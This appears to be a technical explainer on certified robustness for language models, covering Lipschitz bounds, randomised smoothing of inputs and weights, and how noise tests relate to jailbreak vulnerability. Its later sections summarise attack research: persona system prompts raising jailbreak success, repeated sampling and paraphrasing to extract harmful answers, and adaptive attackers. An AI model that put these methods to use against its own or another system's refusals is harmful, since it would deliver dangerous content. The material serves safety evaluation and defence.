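| Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 39.4% | 0.7 billion | 148,480 |
| 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion | 14 |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion | 292 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion | 160 |

Matching the ordinary model required four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴. With ordinary margins, that bound certifies a radius of roughly 10⁻²⁶⁴. The smallest positive number FP32 can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the certificate covers no change that can be made in that format. The model with a bound of 10 has a meaningful guarantee, but its accuracy is little more than half the ordinary model's.

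Newhouse and colleagues suspect that the true constant is far below 10²⁶⁴, because the activations stayed small on a batch of 393,000 tokens. This evidence is indirect, since small activations can still change quickly. A model with about 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, had a much better tradeoff between accuracy and the bound, reaching 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. Its loss was also lower than a public baseline's (1.29 against 1.47), though the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

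Later work has not closed the gap for large models. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) presents a design with a proven Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the query, the vector used to look up information in the context. The proof holds the context fixed, so it doesn't cover edits to the rest of the prompt. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies local bounds for selected parts of an existing model, TinyLlama, but its guarantee for a whole model depends on assumptions about the other parts.

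In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design common in image recognition. Size is probably not the main obstacle, because LipNeXt, an image model without attention, has reached a billion parameters with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

### Passing intervals through the network

Interval propagation starts from a specific input and a range for each of its numbers. It then computes a range for every number in each layer, one layer at a time, up to the logits. The lowest possible value of a weighted sum combines the low end of every term that has a positive weight with the high end of every term that has a negative weight. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of a range gives the ends of the new range. If the top answer's lowest possible logit is above the highest possible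 logit of every other answer, no input in the starting ranges can change the answer.

Take two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, and a network that computes

u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  v = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The logit of A is u, and the logit of B is v + 0.7. Without any perturbation, A leads by 1.5 to 1.2.

| Allowed change to each input | Range of A | Range of B | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 1.1 to 1.3 | yes |
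| ±0.1 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.0 to 1.4 | no |

The answer is safe at ±0.1. The gap between A and B is 2x₂ − 0.7, because x₁ cancels out, so the gap stays between 0.1 and 0.5. The intervals for u and v don't reflect this cancellation because they are computed separately, as if x₁ could be high in one and low in the other. They can certify changes only up to 0.075, half the true limit of 0.15.

For text, the starting range for each number in a word's embedding can run from the lowest to the highest value among the word's allowed synonyms. If each of 20 words has five allowed forms, there are about 10¹⁴ versions of the text, and one pass through the network covers them all. Po-Sen Huang and colleagues applied the method to text classifiers in 2019. The ranges contain many points that match no word, so La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's objection to balls around embeddings applies to them too.

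Attention is easier to handle with intervals than with a global constant, because its weights lie between 0 and 1 and the starting ranges are finite. But attention also multiplies uncertain numbers together, which widens the ranges. If two numbers each lie between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 0.81 and 1.21. The excess width builds up from layer to layer, so the method loses precision in deep models.

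Intervals around the weights can cover every possible rounding of a model, but the resulting bounds must allow for all the errors pushing the result in the same direction. If each of 4,096 terms in a sum may be off by δ, the bound on the total error is 4,096δ. Independent errors of that size would typically add up to only about 64δ.

### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing needs no information about the model's internals. It turns a classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which runs f on many copies of the input, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common answer.

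Let p be the probability that f answers A on a noisy copy of x. To find a certified radius, work out how far p can fall when the input moves by a distance r:

1. Let t be the position of a noisy copy along the direction of the move, measured from x. Before the move, t has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. Afterwards its mean is r.
2. The move multiplies the probability density at each point by exp((rt − r²/2)/σ²). This factor increases with t, so points with a low t lose the most probability.
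3. In the worst case, f therefore answers A only where t is low. For these points to have a total probability of p, they must be the ones with t ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p). Here Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a normal variable falls with probability p.
4. After the move, the same points have a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

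A keeps its majority as long as this last value is above one half, which means that r must be less than

σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 if p is 90% and 1.16 if p is 99%. Brau and colleagues show that this is another Lipschitz bound. For any f, Φ⁻¹ of its averaged probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, so the method works for models with ordinary attention.

Smoothing takes a lot of computation, because estimating p requires running the model on many noisy copies of the input. Even if the model answers A on every copy, the 3/n rule for trials without a failure limits the certified radius to 2.3σ for 300 copies and 4.0σ for 100,000. Increasing σ extends the radius more effectively than adding copies, but also makes the noisy inputs harder to classify.

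The guarantee applies only to g, not to f run without the noise and the vote. The original model f could answer A on nearly every noisy copy of x and still answer B at a point right next to x.

### Hiding and deleting words

Gaussian noise would turn tokens into vectors that match no word, so the text versions of smoothing hide or delete words instead. Suppose the software keeps s of a text's n words at random and hides the rest. If an attacker changes d words, the chance that none of the changed words stays visible is

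C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Whenever all the changed words are hidden, the original and the altered text look the same to the model. The probability of any answer can therefore shift by at most one minus this chance.

With 4 of 20 words visible, changing one word can shift the probability of an answer by at most 20 percentage points, changing two by 37 and changing three by 51. If the model chooses between two answers and gives A a probability of 95%, A is certain to keep its majority after two changes but not after three. With 10 words visible, even one change could shift the probability by 50 points, which is too much to certify any answer. The model must therefore be able to classify a text from a small part of it.

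*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied a variant to GPT-3.5. The method first uses a language model to reduce the text to its most important words. It fills the hidden positions with similar words instead of leaving them blank, and discards noisy copies whose meaning differs too much from the rest. The table gives the average number of word changes certified with 1,000 noisy copies of each text.

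| Task | Hiding words only | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 1.24 | 1.58 |
| News topics (AG News) | 2.78 | 3.51 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.80 | 1.16 |

These figures give a weaker guarantee than a full proof. The formula multiplies the limit on the shift by a "stability factor" between 0 and 1, which the procedure takes as given. Any value below 1 increases the radius. The proof also requires the filled-in words to depend only on the visible ones, but Wang and colleagues used synonyms of the hidden words, so a changed word can affect the result even when it is hidden. Finally, the radius counts changes to the shortened text, whereas an attacker edits the full text and might influence which words are kept.

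Randomly deleting tokens gives guarantees against insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. If the software deletes each token with probability ψ, it removes all traces of r edits with probability at least ψʳ, so no answer's probability can shift by more than 1 − ψʳ. With ψ = 90% and the same 95% majority, any five edits shift the probability by at most 41 percentage points, so the answer stays the same.

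Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, raise the deletion rate for longer texts, because these often remain recognisable after heavy deletion. This complicates the proof, since an insertion or deletion also changes the rate. They tested RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, on two sets of reviews, a spam detection task and an unreliable news task. The mean certified radius was over 50% larger on average than with earlier methods, and accuracy on unaltered texts fell by no more than 2 percentage points. Each certificate took 5,000 runs of the model.

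They also report that the typical number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. An increase that large requires only four or five more certified edits, because a 200-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10 million one-token substitutions.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a rough substitute for similarity of meaning. A certificate for even one edit guarantees that the prediction stays the same when "not" is deleted, although that deletion can reverse the meaning. This is less of a problem when classifying spam or news topics, because one word rarely changes the correct answer.

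### Smoothing the weights of Qwen2.5-7B

The smoothing proof works for any vector, so Chen and colleagues applied it to a model's weights. Their smoothed score is the average benchmark score, from 0 to 1, over copies of the model with Gaussian noise in all the weights. If this average is p, and fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance r, the new average is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

Qwen2.5-7B has a reported smoothed score of at least 0.9 on the safety test AdvBench at σ = 0.003. This guarantees a score above 0.5 if r is less than 0.003 × 1.28 = 0.0038. A score above 0.5 means that the noisy copies refuse more than half of the harmful requests on average. The guarantee is above 0.8 if r is less than 0.0013.

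For the model's 7.6 billion weights, the noise that the model withstands has a length of about 0.003 × √7,600,000,000 = 260. (Chen and colleagues give 251, which corresponds to 7 billion weights.) This is about 68,000 times the certified radius.

The difference comes from the number of dimensions, since the noise typically moves the weights by only about 0.003 along any one direction. The proof must cover models whose safety depends entirely on one direction, so noise in the other directions doesn't increase the radius.

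Chen and colleagues also measured how far real training moves the weights:

| Change to the weights | Distance | Multiple of 0.0038 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on harmful examples (AdvBench) | 0.071 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on Alpaca, low learning rate | 0.25 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 820 |
| Between Qwen2.5-7B's base and chat versions | 26 | 6,800 |
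| From Qwen2.5-7B to its long-context version | 152 | 40,000 |
| From Qwen2.5-Math-7B to DeepSeek's distilled version | 359 | 93,000 |

None of these changes falls within the certified radius of 0.0038, which is too small to cover even deleting a single weight of 0.02. Chen and colleagues list a guaranteed region of 0.01, but at that distance their formula guarantees a score of only about 0.02. They also describe all the fine-tuned models as lying within the basin, although the DeepSeek model's figure of 359 exceeds their basin size of 251.

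Adding more noise can't solve the problem, because covering the longer Alpaca run with the same smoothed score would require a σ of about 2.5. That is roughly 400 times the level at which Qwen2.5-7B stopped writing any correct programs.

As with inputs, the guarantee covers only the smoothed model. The fine-tuned model that developers normally release has no noise in its weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Chen and colleagues suggest using one randomly drawn noisy copy, and offer a further theorem to show that its score should be close to the average. That theorem requires the benchmark score to have a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights. A right-or-wrong score has no such constant, because it jumps whenever an answer flips. A single copy could therefore score far from the average. For example, an average refusal rate of 0.5 could mean that every noisy copy refuses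 half of the requests, or that half the copies refuse all of them and the other half refuse none.

### The case for loose bounds

Chen and colleagues accept that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the guaranteed region. They reply that the radius is only a lower limit, which holds even for training that moves straight in the worst direction. Most training doesn't, so it can usually go much further before it does any harm. This is a fair account of what a lower limit means, but experiments still have to show that ordinary fine-tuning is safe.

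They also see the bound as a reason to widen basins, because the radius grows in proportion to σ. They loosely extend the argument to prompt changes. A basin ten times as wide with the same score would have a radius of 0.038, still only about half the shortest distance in the table.

Brau and colleagues argue for certificates more generally, since defences without a proof have often looked strong until someone designed a better attack. A correct certificate can't fail this way, however small its radius, because it covers every attack within that radius, including those nobody has invented yet.

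Lipschitz bounds are also useful in training. The transformers by Newhouse and colleagues trained stably without layer normalisation, but training broke down when the same design had no limits on its weights. Bounds can also help with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to hide the influence of any single example. The amount of noise depends on how large one example's gradient can be, and a Lipschitz bound with respect to the weights can limit that size before training starts. A loose bound is still valid but leads to more noise than necessary.

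## What stability under noise says about vulnerability to attack

Because certified radii for large language models are small, developers mostly rely on noise tests, which take little compute. Whether a model that passes is also harder to attack depends on the shape of the boundary between one answer and another. Researchers worked out the basic geometry on image classifiers, whose inputs are long lists of numbers.

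### The square-root law

Suppose an input lies at a distance r from a flat boundary. The shortest change that alters the answer heads straight for the boundary and has length r. A step of length t in a random direction v, where v has length 1, gets only t × (v·n) closer, where n is the unit vector pointing at the boundary. In d dimensions the squares of v's components add up to 1, so they average 1/d, and v·n is typically about 1/√d in size. Reaching the boundary therefore takes a random step of about

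t ≈ r√d

If the boundary is 0.1 away in 10,000 dimensions, a random step has to be about 10 long to reach it, which is 100 times the length of the shortest step that would. The same calculation gave the factor of about 84,000 between the gradient direction and a random one in a model with 7 billion weights.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved the law for linear classifiers with any number of answers in *Robustness of classifiers*. The law describes typical directions, but the distance to the boundary varies widely. About 90% of random lines through the input meet the boundary at a distance of 0.5 to 16 times r√d.

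An attacker who can move only within a random subspace of m dimensions, but chooses the best direction there, must move about r√(d/m) to change the prediction, where d is the total number of dimensions and r is the distance needed when every direction is available. With 100 of the 10,000 dimensions, that distance is about 1.0, a tenth of what random noise needs. Roughly the same formula applies to someone who controls only a few tokens' embeddings, if the prediction depends about equally on every token's embedding.

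Fawzi and colleagues present the law as encouraging, since a classifier can tolerate a lot of random noise even on inputs very close to the boundary. The law is also a problem for security, because a classifier that usually withstands random noise of length 10 may still fail when an attacker chooses a change of length 0.1.

### When the boundary curves

Real boundaries are curved, and random noise moves an input far enough for the curvature to matter. Over a sideways distance t, a boundary with radius of curvature R departs from a flat one by about t²/2R. In the example t is 10, so the departure is 50/R. Keeping it below a tenth of the original distance of 0.1 requires an R of at least 5,000. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem for curved boundaries requires a radius at least this large, and the range it allows widens as curvature grows. They report that image networks followed the square-root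 law closely, which suggests that those networks' boundaries are nearly flat at this scale.

If the boundary curves enough, noise can cause either more or fewer errors than the law predicts. If the region with the original answer is a ball of radius 0.1 centred on the input, a step of 0.1 in any direction reaches the edge, so random noise is as damaging as an attack of the same size. Suppose instead that the wrong answer occupies a ball of radius 1 whose nearest point is 0.1 from the input. An attacker still needs a step of only 0.1, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 moves the input by about 10, almost entirely at right angles to the direction of the ball, and practically never lands in it. Weaker noise misses it too. With σ = 0.1, a flat boundary at the same distance would cause errors in 16% of noisy copies.

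### What the error rate reveals

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) drew a different conclusion from the same geometry in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Random noise must be much larger than an attack to cause an error, but for a flat decision boundary this gap is predictable, so the error rate under noise determines the distance to the nearest error.

Gaussian noise that gives every number in the input a standard deviation of σ also has a standard deviation of σ along n. An error occurs when the noise along n exceeds r. If μ is the error rate and Φ the normal cumulative distribution function, then

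μ = 1 − Φ(r/σ),  r = σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ)

If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the distance r to a flat boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. In 10,000 dimensions, the noise has a length of 0.1 × √10,000 = 10, about 43 times r. Adding dimensions makes the noise longer but doesn't change r. Two classifiers with flat boundaries and the same error rate at the same σ are therefore equally easy to attack, and a noise test ranks such classifiers correctly.

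The test is informative only if it produces some errors. If 300 noisy copies cause none, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, so r is at least 0.23. A million copies without an error would raise that lower bound only to 0.45. Increasing σ until errors appear is a better use of computing time than testing more copies.

Ford and colleagues tested five image classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level σ that caused errors 1% of the time, then used repeated gradient steps to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances they found were close to those predicted for a flat decision boundary.

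For an individual image, though, the rate of one kind of error under noise can be a poor guide to the distance to another kind. In one test on a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.25, and a search aimed at that class found one at 0.19. A search open to any wrong class found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

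Training can also change how stability under noise relates to vulnerability to attack. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images mainly increased the noise that a classifier could withstand, while training on attacked images mainly increased the distance to the nearest error. A noise test may therefore overstate how well a model trained with noise resists attack.

A theorem about Gaussian distributions removes the assumption of flatness, but it concerns inputs that already contain noise. If a share μ of noisy copies are errors, and μ is below one half, at least half of all noisy copies lie within σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. In the example above, that distance is 0.23 whatever the shape of the boundary. The theorem has no converse. Frequent errors prove that typical noisy inputs are close to an error, but an absence of errors proves nothing about the clean input, as the example of the small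 ball shows. (Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by taking a vote over noisy copies instead of trusting the clean input.)

### From numbers to tokens

The embeddings of a 20-token prompt, with 4,000 numbers per token, have 80,000 dimensions in total. By the square-root law, a chosen change to them could therefore be about 280 times shorter than a random change with the same effect. Nobody can make such a small change by typing, because the smallest edit to the text replaces, adds or deletes a whole token, which moves an embedding a long way.

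An attacker's token edits can do more harm than random ones because the attacker has many to choose from. If the possible one-token replacements shift the margin by amounts that follow a bell curve around zero, the most harmful of the million or so replacements available for a 20-token prompt would shift it by about five standard deviations. The attacker's advantage should grow with several edits, because random shifts partly cancel and chosen ones add up.

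The measured gap between random and chosen replacements is smaller than this. When Chan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in 300 encyclopedia passages, GPT-2's negative log-likelihood rose from 3.92 to 4.81 with random tokens and to 5.38 with chosen ones. With 30% replaced, it rose to 8.52 with random tokens and 11.03 with chosen ones. Chosen tokens therefore raised it about 1.6 times as much as random ones at 5% and 1.5 times as much at 30%, so their advantage did not grow with the number of edits.

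The effects of random replacements don't cancel out here, because almost any out-of-place token makes text less predictable. The score probably exaggerates this by also counting how improbable the inserted tokens are. The gradient was also poor at predicting the harm from individual tokens. When the search tried only the token that the gradient ranked as most harmful at each position, the score at 30% was 8.91, barely above the random result. Trying 100 candidates per position raised it to 11.65. Most of the damage came from testing many options, which is consistent with a model that responds very nonlinearly when whole tokens change. Activation plateaus are consistent with this too, because the output barely changes near the original vector, which makes it hard to predict from there where the output will jump.

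Random and chosen changes can still have different effects when the text stays the same. A tokenizer normally turns "revolution" into one token, but "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" spell the same word. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on puzzles about the letters in words. After ordinary training, splits drawn uniformly at random cut the model's accuracy by 29.8%. Fine-tuning on text split randomly with an existing method, StochasTok, almost eliminated the loss on splits drawn by the same method.

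When a search chose splits to favour a wrong answer, StochasTok did significantly worse than two variants that draw splits uniformly. StochasTok draws some splits more often than others and never draws some at all, so an attacker can choose splits the model has not seen. In this case the model was robust only to the kind of noise used in training.

### Attack prompts far from the original request

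Many attacks on chatbots surround a harmful request with a lot of other text. The full prompt may differ from the plain request by hundreds of tokens, so robustness to small changes in the plain request doesn't cover it. Fort's embedding attacks also had no limit on their length.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, show how much a model's stability on plain requests can differ from its stability under attack. They changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. They used the default prompt and five personality descriptions, none of them written to affect safety. The seven models they tested never complied with a plain harmful request under any of the six prompts, so by that test their refusals were perfectly stable.

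The same changes had large effects when the prompts were attacks. One attack method succeeded against Llama-2-7B 2% of the time under the default setting and 58% under a "conscientious" personality. In another combination, the success rate fell from 54% to 2%. Across 15 role prompts that users had shared, the success rate ranged from 10 percentage points below the default of 14% to 50 points above it.

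Park and colleagues emphasise that at least one personality raised attack success in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack. That count is less informative than the sizes of the shifts, because if the default and the five personalities were interchangeable and ties were rare, at least one personality would be expected to beat the default in five-sixths of the combinations, or 17.5 of 21.

The same personality could make one attack more effective and have no effect on another. The position of the model's hidden state along a direction associated with refusal was a better predictor of vulnerability. A noise test measures how much the state moves, not its position.

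### Comparisons across models

Noise tests are a good substitute for attack tests only if models that are more sensitive to noise are also easier to attack, and Tao and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they are. They distinguish random noise, which can affect many models alike, from attacks, which are tailored to one model. Their models responded similarly to word-level noise, but their responses to character-level noise differed by tokenizer. A response that all models share can't explain why some are easier to attack, and differences that come from the tokenizer may have little to do with refusing harmful requests.

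Vulnerability can differ even between models trained in the same way. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 one-billion-parameter models from 25 data recipes, varying the random seeds of pretraining and safety training. They collected 20 responses from each model to every prompt in a shared set of attacks, and correlated the models' non-refusal rates across prompts.

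| What differs between two models | Correlation of non-refusal rates | Best of 91 attack templates stays the best |
|---|---|---|
| Seed of the safety training | 0.984 | 67% |
| Seed of the pretraining | 0.811 | 27% |
| Data recipe | 0.779 | – |

A correlation of 0.811 means that mostly the same prompts are dangerous for both models. The remaining difference comes almost entirely from the pretraining seed, since changing the data as well lowers the correlation by only another 0.032. A general fragility score might predict which prompts are dangerous for both, but it is unlikely to identify the attack that works best on a particular copy.

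General measures of quality are equally inconsistent predictors of vulnerability, and even the sign of the correlation can depend on the attack. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), models with higher MMLU scores were much better at refusing openly harmful requests but tended to be more vulnerable to disguised ones, possibly because they follow instructions better. They had no significant advantage against an attack spread over several turns.

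In a larger study, *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) found that a model's answers to harmless questions can help predict its vulnerability to attack. They sent 2,622 probes to models from 24 providers, converted the answers to embeddings, and placed models with similar answers close together on a map. They then predicted the attack success rates of 79 models from their positions on the map. Maps built from non-harmful probes predicted these rates about as well as maps built from a typical harmful category.

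With 50 probes, the method identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing. Most of that precision came from direct measurement. The prediction was a weighted average of the map's estimate and the success rate on the probes, and the success rate had 84% of the weight with 50 probes and 17% with one. The map is most useful when a tester can run no more than about five probes.

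Helm and colleagues compared the content of answers, including how readily a model refuses, and did not measure how much the answers change under noise. The 0.94 is also based on a judge that counts an answer as a success if it has at least ten characters and contains no standard refusal phrase. Success rates from a second judge, a language model, correlated with these at 0.86.

Evidence for a link is more direct within a single model. Cheng and colleagues report that their SALMAN score also worked under strong perturbations and helped guide attacks, although they compared only the top and bottom of the ranking.

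Many published success rates are also too uncertain for fine comparisons. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) lists attack papers from the previous three years and finds that only about 5% of them statistically test how success rates vary with the prompt.

### Turning input changes into weight changes

Chen and colleagues propose another link between robustness to noise and robustness to attacks. They argue that a model with a wide basin around its weights is also protected against changes to its prompts, because a change to the embeddings can be rewritten as a change to the weights.

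The first layer of a language model is a table with one vector per token. Replacing token e in a prompt with token e′ swaps the vector w_e for w_e′. Leaving the prompt alone and overwriting the table's entry for e with w_e′ sends the same vectors to the next layer. That weight change has length ‖w_e − w_e′‖, and replacing k different tokens gives a total of

D = √(Σᵢ ‖w_eᵢ − w_eᵢ′‖²)

The smoothing bound for weights then applies, with D as the distance that the weights move.

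Some pairs of tokens are close enough for this to be plausible. Chen and colleagues cite "hi" with and without a leading space, and certain punctuation marks and special tokens. They acknowledge that only a small fraction of replacements have such negligible effects.

The fraction appears to be tiny. The certified radius for Qwen2.5-7B's safety score was 0.0038. Two embeddings of 4,000 numbers that differ by 0.01 in each number are 0.63 apart, more than 160 times the radius. To fall within it, they could differ by only about 0.00006 per number.

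Many edits can't be rewritten this way. Overwriting an entry changes every occurrence of that token, so it can't reproduce an edit to one "the" among several. It also can't reproduce added text, because changing entries in the table doesn't create new positions. Chen and colleagues exclude attacks that greatly alter the number of tokens or use random capital letters to make words split differently, so their argument doesn't cover the long attack prompts described above.

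They also use the argument in reverse to explain why models that are fragile to weight changes are easy to attack. They note that for a damaging change to the embedding layer, some change to the input has the same effect. But that input is generally a blend of many tokens, which someone can feed into an open model's embeddings but can't type into a chatbot. The worst weight direction they found can also involve every layer, and only changes to the first layer can be rewritten as input changes. They call this part of their analysis heuristic, which seems right.

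### Attacks by random trial

Noise tests say most about attackers who use noise themselves. Someone can repeat a request many times, with or without random changes to the wording, and keep any harmful answer that appears. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can keep trying can therefore exploit a failure rate that looks negligible in a small test.

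In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful queries without any attack prompt. They compared the results with a single answer built from the most probable token at each step.

| Model | Harmful single answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
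| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, 63% of queries that a model always refuses would still end up in the last column. Olmo's 17.9% implies that the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's refusals, but the rate could be higher for models that word their refusals differently.

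Ordinary rewording changed these probabilities greatly. Angell and colleagues took 309 of the queries and had another model write 25 plain paraphrases of each. For one query, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst paraphrase. A tester who sampled a few answers to the original wording would almost certainly have called the refusal stable.

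Estimating such small probabilities by plain sampling is slow, so they used importance sampling. They sampled answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose the original gives harmful answers 0.01% of the time and the altered copy 10%. Plain sampling of 500 answers would probably find none. The altered copy would produce about 50, with an average weight of 0.001, and 50 × 0.001 / 500 recovers the 0.01%. In their tests, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights.

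### Extrapolating to rare failures

A company may test 1,000 queries before release and then receive millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, to estimate the worst query in a much larger set. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior.
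2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries with a score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to predict the highest score among n queries.

The line means that −log p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a p of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has 1%. Then −log p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of two-thirds, and the forecast continues as follows:

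| Queries | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest p | 0.1% | 1% | 4.6% | 13% | 26% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, p was usually the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

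A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted harmful answers in repeated samples, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. The average error in p was 0.17, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the worst query's p would exceed one half.

These forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as later ones, and that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the tail. Suppose one query in 50,000 is of a special kind that always works. A line fitted to the ordinary queries can't reveal that such queries exist. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including one, and a deployment with 100,000 has an 86% chance.

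Angell and colleagues make a similar forecast without fitting a line. If F is the share of test queries whose p is at most some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold is 1 − Fⁿ. When they used 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to predict the rest, the forecasts matched well. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every question had wordings in both groups. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method works on new questions.

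Success rates are hard to extrapolate to more attempts because a curve that seems to have levelled off can rise again. Suppose half of a set of harmful requests succeed with probability 1% per attempt and the other half with probability 0.001%. About 50% will have succeeded after 1,000 attempts on each, 55% after 10,000, and 82% after 100,000. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) tested repeated random attacks on 400 prompts, with about 10,000 attempts, and found that success did not follow a fixed power law, contrary to earlier work. Leaving out the prompts that never succeeded lowered a fitted measure of Llama's resistance from 2.75 to 2.05.

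Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on queries drawn from a fixed distribution. They acknowledge that an attacker who adjusts each query based on the last response also breaks this assumption. Such an attacker can get a harmful response much sooner than someone who keeps drawing queries from the same distribution.
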